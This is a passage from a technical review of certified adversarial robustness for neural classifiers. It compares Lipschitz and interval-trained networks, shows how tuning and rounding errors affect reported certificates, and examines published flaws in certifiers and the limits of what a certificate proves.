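### ImageNet and the lead of randomised smoothing

For ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained a separate LipNeXt for each of two radii. Each cell gives ordinary accuracy, then certified accuracy.

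| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Radius 36/255 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51M | No | 45.6% / 35.0% | 18.8% / 14.2% |
| BRONet | 86M | No | 49.3% / 37.6% | |
| BRONet | 86M | Yes | 52.3% / 40.7% | |
| LipNeXt | 1B | No | 55.9% / 40.3% | 40.2% / 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2B | No | 57.0% / 41.2% | 41.0% / 22.4% |

A radius of 1 on ImageNet lets the adversary change every value by almost the same amount as a radius of 36/255 on CIFAR-10, because an ImageNet picture has many more values. On a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a radius of 1 allows a change of 0.66/255 to every value.

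At radius 1, LipNeXt's certified accuracy is 8.2 points higher than LiResNet's, and its ordinary accuracy is more than twice as high. But the larger LipNeXt has about 40 times as many parameters, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from its design and how much from its size. At radius 36/255, LipNeXt's certified accuracy is 3.6 points higher than BRONet's when neither network uses generated images, but only half a point higher than that of the BRONet that does.

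Randomised smoothing achieves far higher certified accuracy at radius 1. Cohen and colleagues reached 37% in 2019, and Carlini and colleagues reached 54% in 2022 with a model whose ordinary accuracy was 77%. Hu and colleagues compare LipNeXt with smoothing in their appendix, but not numerically. They object to smoothing's small risk of a false certificate and to the computation it requires, which has limited most evaluations to 1,000 test images or fewer.

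These are good reasons to prefer a Lipschitz network in some applications, but they cannot explain a difference of more than 30 points. With 500 test images, the sampling error is about 4.4 points either way, and an error rate of 0.1% per certificate hardly changes the total. Pretraining probably explains some of the difference, since Carlini and colleagues used a classifier trained on far more images than ImageNet's usual training set contains. Hu and colleagues point out in the *Recipe* paper that nobody has shown the gap to be a fundamental limitation of deterministic certificates.

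### Interval training in the maximum norm

Most work in the maximum norm trains a seven-layer convolutional network and certifies it with a complete verifier. Each table cell again gives ordinary accuracy, then certified accuracy. The first three rows come from Kaulen and colleagues, the fourth from De Palma (an average of six runs), and the last two from Melis and colleagues.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
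|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds only | 69.2% / 56.0% | 51.0% / 35.4% | 32.1% / 21.6% |
| SABR | 80.2% / 64.4% | 54.9% / 35.0% | 40.6% / 28.9% |
| MTL-IBP | 79.9% / 64.5% | 54.2% / 35.3% | 39.8% / 30.7% |
| CC-Dist | 81.6% / 64.4% | 55.2% / 35.1% | 43.9% / 27.6% |
| AD-CERT | 79.2% / 65.1% | 53.7% / 35.8% | 40.1% / 28.2% |
| SortNet | 67.7% / 56.9% | 54.8% / 40.4% | 25.7% / 18.2% |

Combining attacks with interval bounds in training helps most at small radii. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, it adds more than 8 points of certified accuracy and at least 10 points of ordinary accuracy over plain interval training. At 8/255, it adds a few points of ordinary accuracy but almost nothing to certified accuracy, which is within a point of 35% for all five interval methods.

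SortNet, a network built to be 1-Lipschitz in the maximum norm, reaches 40.4% certified accuracy at radius 8/255 but does poorly at the smaller radii. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limitations at radius 8/255.

The methods now reach about the same certified accuracy on MNIST. At a radius of 0.3, Kaulen and colleagues certified 94.0% with plain interval training, and AD-CERT's result also rounds to 94.0%.

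### How tuning changes the rankings

Papers usually report results for each method at one choice of settings, which can mislead because the settings trade ordinary accuracy for certified accuracy. Suppose method A reaches 80% ordinary and 64% certified accuracy, while method B reaches 78% and 65%. Neither is better on both measures, but with other settings A might beat B on both.

For each method and benchmark, Kaulen and colleagues therefore ran an automated search of 300 trials over all the settings, including learning rate, training radius and schedule. They kept the Pareto front, which is the set of configurations that no other configuration beat on one measure without losing on the other.

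Older methods achieved higher accuracy than previously reported. CTBench, an earlier benchmark that tuned each method by grid search, reported 67.6% ordinary and 57.1% certified accuracy for CROWN-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Kaulen and colleagues reached 76.3% and 60.9% with the same method. Shifting gradually from the ordinary loss to the worst-case loss was important, although later work had dropped this step as unnecessary.

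Poor tuning can also exaggerate the difference between two methods. On TinyImageNet, CTBench put MTL-IBP 6.8 points ahead of SABR in certified accuracy. After the new search, the lead shrank to 1.8 points, and SABR had higher ordinary accuracy.

Tuning also affects comparisons with the newest methods. On TinyImageNet, AD-CERT's certified accuracy of 28.2% was higher than every result that Melis and colleagues compared it with, most of which came from CTBench. The better-tuned MTL-IBP certifies 30.7% with almost the same standard accuracy and doesn't need a teacher model.

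The AD-CERT paper reports certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 of 65.2% for AD-CERT and 59.8% for CC-Dist, using the same teacher and AD-CERT's settings for both. De Palma's own runs of CC-Dist averaged 64.4%, so AD-CERT's lead shrinks from 5.4 points to 0.8 when each method uses its own settings and teacher.

Another problem is that researchers commonly tune their settings on the test images. Kaulen and colleagues did this in their main comparison, then repeated the CIFAR-10 search with 20% of the training images set aside for validation. At 2/255, the test-tuned front was better throughout than the validation-tuned one for every method. They conclude that published results substantially overstate how well these networks do on new images. Some of the drop may instead come from training on fewer images.

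Fair comparisons also take a lot of computation. At 2/255, verifying the selected SABR and MTL-IBP networks took 2,896 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. A limit of 100 seconds gave the same Pareto fronts in 435 hours.

### Larger networks

For years, adding parameters barely improved Lipschitz networks. In the *Recipe* paper, Hu and colleagues report that LiResNet gained less and less from added blocks after about a dozen, even though it still could not fit all of CIFAR-10's training images. They suggest that each layer's bound is slightly loose and that the looseness compounds with depth, so training restricts a deep network too much.

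LipNeXt's orthogonal layers avoid this looseness and suit modern hardware. Hu and colleagues trained the network in 16-bit arithmetic, where LiResNet sometimes overflowed. BRONet needs complex numbers, and common software supports no comparable low-precision format for them. On eight H100 processors, one pass through ImageNet took 8.9 minutes for a LipNeXt with a billion parameters and 10.5 minutes for a BRONet with 86 million.

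LipNeXt's scaling experiments used 400 randomly chosen ImageNet classes and a certification radius of 1. With 32 layers, widening the network from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. Each doubling of the parameter count added between 1.6 and 2.0 points, with no sign of slowing. Depth helped less, since with 2,048 channels, going from 8 to 16 layers added 2.3 points, but going from 64 to 128 lost 0.1. Among networks with a billion parameters, the best had 32 layers, although one with only 8 was 1.4 points behind.

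On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, making a network larger soon becomes a disadvantage. Increasing LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters raised certified accuracy by 2 points at a radius of 36/255 but lowered it by 2.6 points at 108/255. Hu and colleagues found that still larger networks had better ordinary accuracy but lower certified accuracy. This is *robust overfitting*, in which the network learns large margins around its training images that do not carry over to new ones.

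### More data

Generated images reduce the problem. When Hu and colleagues added training images from a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10, doubling LipNeXt from 256 to 512 million parameters improved its certified accuracy at all three radii.

The extra images help most at large radii. For BRONet with 68 million parameters, they raised certified accuracy by 7.7 points at 36/255 and by 12.0 points at 108/255. They also matter more than the choice of Lipschitz layer. Lai and colleagues used generated images to train networks with seven different ways of controlling the Lipschitz constant, and certified accuracy at 36/255 was between 76.4% and 78.3% for all of them. The Cayley construction from 2021 reached 77.7%, compared with 73.2% for LipNeXt without generated images.

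These results use information from outside CIFAR-10. LipNeXt's generated images come from *Recipe*, in which Hu and colleagues scored each image with a classifier pretrained on 940 million images and discarded the worst 20%.

According to Brau and colleagues, Prach and Lampert found in 2025 that each doubling of the training set adds about 5 points of certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. At that rate, ten times as much data would add about 17 points. The gains must eventually shrink because accuracy cannot exceed 100%, and Brau and colleagues doubt that generated data can keep scaling.

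More training data does not improve certified accuracy if the training method makes the network steeper as the data grows. The LiST method of Chiron and colleagues sets the Lipschitz constant by calibration. When they increased the training set from 10,000 to 50,000 images, the constant rose from 15.7 to 34.7. Ordinary accuracy rose from 77.4% to 86.9%, but certified accuracy at 36/255 fell from 37.6% to 25.8%.

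### Certified and attack-tested accuracy

Researchers usually run AutoAttack, which combines several searches for adversarial perturbations, to put an upper limit on robust accuracy. If AutoAttack fails to make the network misclassify an image but the image has no certificate, either the proof method was too weak or the attack missed a perturbation that causes an error.

An adversarially trained network usually has higher accuracy under attack than a certified one, partly because certified training produces a less robust network. De Palma's experiments with CC-Dist help separate this effect from that of weak proofs, because the adversarially trained teacher and the certified student have the same architecture. The table combines the attack results with the certified accuracies Melis and colleagues list for the same students.

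| Benchmark | Teacher under attack | Student under attack | Student certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 73.3% | 70.7% | 64.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 41.6% | 36.8% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 34.2% | 32.3% | 27.9% |

At 2/255, the teacher's accuracy under attack is 8.7 points above the student's certified accuracy. The student's lower accuracy under attack accounts for 2.6 of these points. Weak proofs can account for at most the other 6.1, and for less if AutoAttack missed some perturbations. At 8/255, most of the gap comes from the student's accuracy under attack, which is 4.8 points below the teacher's. A perfect verifier could add at most 1.3 points to the student's certified accuracy, so progress at this radius requires more robust networks.

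The gap to the best adversarially trained networks is much wider. Brau and colleagues put the highest attack-tested accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 74% for changes of up to 8/255 per value, reached by a network trained on 300 million generated images. De Palma's teacher, a small network trained without those images, reaches 41.6% at the same radius. Most of the gap between 74% and the student's 35.5% is therefore a difference between two adversarially trained networks, unrelated to certification. Brau and colleagues also estimate that scaling adversarial training from 74% to a plateau near 90% would take about a billion times as much computation.

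Chiron and colleagues ran AutoAttack on versions of ResNet-18 at a Euclidean radius of 0.5. Under attack, the network trained adversarially with PGD correctly classified 61.9% of CIFAR-10 test images. The best Lipschitz network in the comparison, trained with LiST and an offset of 3, correctly classified 53.0%, about 9 points lower.

They certified their networks only at a radius of 36/255, or 0.14, while the accuracy under attack is for a radius of 0.5. An image that survives attack at 0.5 should also survive at 0.14, so the difference between the two accuracies is a minimum for the gap at 0.14. With a Lipschitz constant of 32, 41.9% of images survived attack at 0.5 and only 30.8% were certified at 0.14, a gap of at least 11 points. With a constant of 128, the gap was at least 32 points. The global constant does not reflect how flat such a network may be near real images.

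### The cost in ordinary accuracy

In the maximum norm, the loss of ordinary accuracy depends strongly on the radius. On CIFAR-10, De Palma's certified student had 6.7 points lower ordinary accuracy than its adversarially trained teacher at 2/255, and 23 points lower at 8/255 (55.1% against 78.2%). On ImageNet images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, the difference was 12 points at a radius of only 1/255.

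MNIST is an exception. At a radius of 0.3, the ordinary accuracy of AD-CERT's student was only 0.6 percentage points below its teacher's. Melis and colleagues certified the student as correct and robust on 93.98% of images, slightly more than the 93.83% on which the teacher withstood AutoAttack.

For Lipschitz networks at small radii, better designs and more data have recovered much of the lost accuracy on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, Chiron and colleagues measured 93.0% for an ordinary ResNet-18, 87.0% after adversarial training and 78.2% with a Lipschitz constant of 4. LipNeXt, a far larger network, reaches 85.0% when trained without generated images and 92.7% with them. The loss is still large on ImageNet, where LipNeXt reaches 57.0% when trained for a radius of 36/255 and 41.0% when trained for a radius of 1, compared with about 76% for a standard ResNet-50.

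## When a certificate is wrong or covers too little

A certificate can mislead a user in two ways. The program that computes it may break an assumption of the proof, for example by underestimating a norm or rounding numbers. Or the proof may hold but not cover something the user cares about, such as whether the label is correct or whether rotating the image would change it.

### Bounding the norm from above

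Power iteration approaches a layer's spectral norm from below, because each estimate is the factor by which the matrix stretches one vector. Stopping too early therefore makes the certified radius too large.

For example, the matrix diag(3, 2) has norm 3. Starting from the vector (1, 1), the first estimate is 2.55, and one round raises it to 2.86. If ten layers all had this 5% shortfall, the certified radius would be 62% too large. More rounds usually fix this, but no fixed number is always enough, because from the starting vector (0, 1) the estimate stays at 2 however many rounds are run.

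Gram iteration, which Blaise Delattre and colleagues introduced in 2023, approaches the norm from above. Each round replaces the matrix M by MᵀM, which squares every singular value. After n rounds, the method computes the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. This equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, so it is never smaller than the largest one. Taking n further square roots undoes the squaring and gives an upper bound on the norm of M. For diag(3, 2), the bound is 3.61 at the start and 3.14, 3.014 and 3.0003 after one, two and three rounds. Stopping early makes the certified radius smaller than necessary, but the certificate remains valid.

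### Flaws in a published certifier

*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) describes a certifier that uses Gram iteration and is written in Dafny, a programming language whose verifier checks code against a specification. The specification requires that if the program certifies a list of scores at radius ε, any input that produces those scores keeps its predicted class under every perturbation of size up to ε. Dafny verified that the code itself meets this specification, though the proof assumes a few standard facts, such as the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

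They also found three flaws in the reference code for GloRo, the training method that adds a "not certified" class. One was in the power iteration that estimates a layer's norm. After each round, the code divides the vector by its length plus 10⁻⁹ to avoid dividing by zero. If a layer has very small weights, this constant is larger than the length, so the vector shrinks from round to round and the estimated norm comes out too low.

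To exploit this, Tobler and colleagues took an ordinary MNIST network with 98.45% accuracy. They repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last, which leaves the network's true sensitivity essentially unchanged. GloRo's code then reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at a Euclidean radius of 1.58. Within that radius, they found adversarial examples for 8,682 of the certified images, or 86.8% of the 10,000 test images. (Brau and colleagues put the share above 98.42%, which doesn't match this count.) Anyone could publish such a network and falsely claim that it is robust, and a check with GloRo's code would support the claim.

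Another flaw was in the handling of ties. When the code looked for the runner-up class, it ignored every class tied for the top score instead of only the predicted class. It therefore certified an input with all scores equal at any radius, even though it lies exactly on the decision boundary. An attacker who knows the weights can find such inputs by gradient descent. The remaining flaw was a rounding error that made the code compute a Lipschitz constant of zero for weights near 10⁻³⁸ and so certify everything.

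The flaws made little difference for networks that nobody had tampered with. On an MNIST network trained with GloRo, the verified program certified 95.74% of the test images at a radius of 0.3, and GloRo's code certified 95.76%. On a CIFAR-10 network, certified accuracy was 0.22 percentage points lower with the verified program. The verified program is more limited, handling only fully connected ReLU networks without biases. It was also slow because it calculates with exact fractions. Bounding the norms of the CIFAR-10 network took 19 hours, although each prediction then took about 8 milliseconds to certify.

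### Rounding errors

The Dafny proof assumes that the network itself calculates with real numbers. But computers use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits, so they round after nearly every operation.

Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, showed that an attacker can exploit floating-point rounding. They moved an input towards the decision boundary by almost exactly the certified radius, then tried many neighbouring floating-point values. For random linear classifiers, whose certificates are exact in real arithmetic, they found a counterexample more than half the time. For an MNIST neural network, the rate was up to 15%. Both figures include perturbations whose computed size was within the radius only because of rounding. When the true size had to be within the radius, the rates were lower but still above zero.

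Subtracting a small safety margin from every radius is unreliable because the rounding error depends on the number of features and operations. Some attacks succeeded even with a margin of 0.1. Jin and colleagues instead recommend interval arithmetic that always rounds lower ends down and upper ends up.

Lipschitz certificates for neural networks usually understate the true radius by far more than a rounding error, so rounding seems unlikely to invalidate them. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested this on the networks from the Dafny study. In the usual 32-bit format, counterexamples appeared only at radii of about 0.000002 or less. A search among ordinary 8-bit images found none at the radii people use in practice.

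Murray then altered the networks by adding a million to every unit of the last hidden layer and subtracting the effect from the scores. In real arithmetic, this would change almost nothing. But 32-bit floating-point numbers near a million are 1/16 apart, so the rounding errors become large compared with the scores. The altered MNIST network still had 98.33% accuracy, and the real-arithmetic certifier still certified 9,549 test images at radius 0.3. For 24 of them, Murray found another image within the radius that the network classified differently. On an altered CIFAR-10 network, Murray's search disproved 370 certificates, or 7.9%.

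A larger Lipschitz constant cannot repair this, because rounding can make the scores jump between two inputs that are arbitrarily close together. Murray therefore keeps the real-arithmetic constant and bounds the rounding separately. Let m be the computed lead of the top class over class j, and Lᵢⱼ the Lipschitz constant of that lead. The certificate requires

m − Lᵢⱼ ε − E₀ − E₁ > 0

for every rival class. E₀ bounds the rounding error in the lead at the input itself, and E₁ bounds it at every other point within ε. The true lead at the input is at least m − E₀. Moving by ε lowers it by at most Lᵢⱼ ε, and rounding at the new point lowers it by at most E₁. If the lead is 0.8, Lᵢⱼ = 1 and ε = 0.5, the two rounding terms must add up to less than 0.3.

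These terms reduce certified accuracy, as the table shows. For the last column, Murray tightens the bounds by also running the network in 64-bit arithmetic and measuring the difference.

| Dataset and radius | Real arithmetic | 32-bit, worst-case bounds | 32-bit, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 95.4% | 95.2% | 95.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.25 | 79.5% | 78.5% | 79.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | 36.0% | 17.0% | 27.5% |

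The CIFAR-10 network loses the most because the rounding bounds grow with the length of the input, which averages about 200 times the certified radius. A character-recognition network with the same hidden layers loses about one point.

Murray's certifier rejected every false certificate that the searches had found. It computes the norms by Gram iteration in 64-bit arithmetic and adds a bound on the rounding error. This method cuts the CIFAR-10 calculation from hours to about 20 seconds. The proof assistant Rocq has checked the underlying theory, but the certifier is an unverified Python program, so a programming error could still produce a false certificate.

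Lower precision makes the problem much harder. With 16-bit arithmetic, Murray's method certified nothing. Its bounds become useless once the number of inputs to a layer times the relative rounding error reaches 1. In that format, the limit is 2,048 inputs. In bfloat16, which keeps only 8 significant bits, it is 256.

Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt in bfloat16, and Brau and colleagues warn that the validity of its Lipschitz constant therefore depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline. A 32-block LipNeXt applies 96 orthogonal matrices in a row. If rounding made each of them stretch lengths by 0.1%, the constant would be 1.10 instead of 1, and the certified radii would be 10% too large. Using upper bounds on the norms of the finished matrices would correct for this, but rounding while the network runs would still need a separate bound.

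### What a certificate proves about an attack

Even a flawless certifier proves only that a prediction is stable. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* that users will take a certificate to mean more than that.

Their central claim is that a certificate does not show whether an input has already been attacked. An altered picture of a panda that the network labels "gibbon" can also have a certificate. They conclude that only a missing certificate gives a user reliable information to act on.

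This objection is too strong if the user assumes a limit on the attack's size. Suppose an attacker altered the panda picture by 0.5 and changed its label. The original is 0.5 away and has a different label, so any valid certificate for the altered picture must have a radius below 0.5. A user who accepts only radii of at least 0.5 will therefore reject the altered picture. More generally, a certificate of radius ε at the received input proves that no attack of size up to ε has changed its label. Cullen and colleagues accept this guarantee for attackers known to stay within such a limit, but their objection still holds when the limit is unknown.

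A certified label may also be wrong without any attack. In Murray's real-arithmetic results, the CIFAR-10 network had certificates for 46.1% of the test images but was both certified and correct on 36.0%, so about 22% of its certified predictions were wrong. Its error rate over all test images was 42%. Certified predictions were therefore more reliable than average, although no theorem guarantees that they will be.

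Cullen and colleagues also argue that certificates can help attackers, who can skip the certified region and search beyond it. They recommend showing certificates only to trusted users. Restricting access may slow an attacker who can only query the system, but anyone who has the weights can compute the certificates. Either way, the attacker cannot change the prediction within the certified radius.

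They also worry that the word "guarantee" will make organisations neglect other protections. They consider the reply that partial protection is better than none, and that present methods are meant for technical users who understand the limits. They answer that non-technical people will eventually rely on these systems and may misread the claims. This is a good reason to state the norm, the radius and the arithmetic with every certificate, but it is not an argument against using certificates.

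Their criticism of research practice is harder to answer. They say that researchers rarely compare the computing requirements of different kinds of certificate, test mostly on a few standard image datasets, and seldom produce code fit for deployment. An annual competition compares verifiers on shared hardware but leaves out smoothing and Lipschitz methods. Tobler and Murray have made some progress towards the secure code these critics ask for, but so far only for small networks.

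### Changes outside the norm ball

Cullen and colleagues point out that an attacker can also evade a certificate with a change that is large in the certified norm but hardly alters what a person sees. In a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels whose left half is black and right half white, moving the edge by one pixel changes 96 values from 0 to 1. This perturbation has Euclidean size 9.8, about 70 times the radius of 36/255 commonly used on CIFAR-10.

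Converting the certificate to another norm can greatly shrink its radius. It is better to certify robustness to the relevant changes directly, as Kumar and colleagues did for colour shifts. However, someone must list those changes in advance, and an attacker can exploit any change the list omits.

### New inputs and missing certificates

A certified accuracy of 70% is measured on a particular test set. It predicts performance on new inputs, within sampling error, only if they come from the same distribution. For example, a digit classifier with excellent certified accuracy on MNIST will still return a digit when given a photograph of a cat, perhaps with a certificate.

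The certificate for a single prediction needs no such assumption. The program can compute it for any new input without knowing the true label. But the evidence that certified predictions are usually right does not carry over to changed data. The distributional certificates in earlier sections limit the average loss on such data, but only if the change stays within a known budget.

The user also needs a plan for inputs that receive no certificate. The system might refuse to answer, pass the case to a person, or run a slower verifier. A slower verifier makes sense when many failures come from a loose bound. On Murray's CIFAR-10 network, 53.9% of the test images had no certificate. Attacks changed the prediction for 33.4% of all test images, so no verifier could have certified those. The predictions for the other 20.5% may be robust.

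If a system refuses to answer when an input has no certificate, attackers can try to make the certificate disappear. Moving an input by ε lowers its Lipschitz-certified radius by at most ε, so the original input needs a radius of 2ε to guarantee that the attacked input still has a radius of ε. Against attacks of size 36/255 on CIFAR-10, the smaller LipNeXt network provably keeps the right label on 71.2% of the images. It provably keeps both the right label and a certificate of radius 36/255 on only 59.2%, which is its certified accuracy at 72/255. In a system that cannot safely pause, such as a moving car, losing the certificate may itself cause harm.

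### Segmentation, tables and text

The Lipschitz argument requires only a distance between inputs and a bound on how fast the scores change, so it also applies outside image classification, and it hardly changes for tables of numbers. Murray certified a network that sorts particle collisions into two classes from 28 measurements. On a test set of 500,000 examples, its ordinary accuracy was 71.9%, and its certified accuracy in 32-bit arithmetic was 62.0% with the 64-bit measurements.

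Semantic segmentation assigns a class, such as "road" or "pedestrian", to every pixel. Certifying each pixel separately can overestimate how many pixels an attacker can change, because the same perturbation has to change them all. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* accounts for this by bounding the pixels together. If the network has Lipschitz constant L, a perturbation of size ε changes the full list of scores by at most Lε. Changing the class of a pixel with certified radius r requires changing its scores by at least Lr. Each pixel has its own scores, so the squared changes add up, and an attacker can change a set of pixels only if the sum of their r² is at most ε².

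Suppose every pixel of a 1,024 by 1,024 picture has a certified radius of 0.001, and ε = 0.1. No pixel is individually certified at ε, but an attacker can change at most (0.1/0.001)² = 10,000 of them, about 1% of the picture. In general, the worst case can be found by sorting the pixels by radius and adding up their squared radii, smallest first, for as long as the total stays within ε².

On Cityscapes, a street-scene dataset, this method guaranteed that at least 81.8% of pixels would be correct on average at ε = 0.1, and took about 0.1 seconds per picture. Randomised smoothing reached 83.1% with a different network, but took about 62 seconds. The speed makes certified segmentation possible in real time, but the guarantee covers only very small changes. An attacker limited to ε = 0.1 could change at most 650 of a picture's 3.1 million colour values by one step on the 8-bit scale.

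The same paper certified a network that marks polyps in images from inside the bowel. The certificate could not rule out an attack that hides up to 61% of the polyp pixels at ε = 0.1, or up to 87% at ε = 0.3. These bounds are too weak for a doctor to rely on, although the true worst case may be milder, because the proof also covers score changes that no perturbation of the image could produce.

Text requires a different distance because a letter cannot change by 0.01. Brau and colleagues describe a method by Abad Rocamora and colleagues that uses a version of the Levenshtein distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. The method bounds each layer's Lipschitz constant with respect to this distance, so a single run of the network can certify robustness to a number of edits. The number of edits is always whole, so a radius of 1.7 protects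 against one edit and a radius of 0.9 against none. Standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant, so the method does not directly apply to the transformers behind today's language models.

Edit distance is also a poor measure of how much a sentence's meaning has changed. Changing one letter turns "the food is now good" into "the food is not good". If a classifier labels the first sentence as praise and that label is certified against any one-letter change, it must also label the second as praise, which is wrong.
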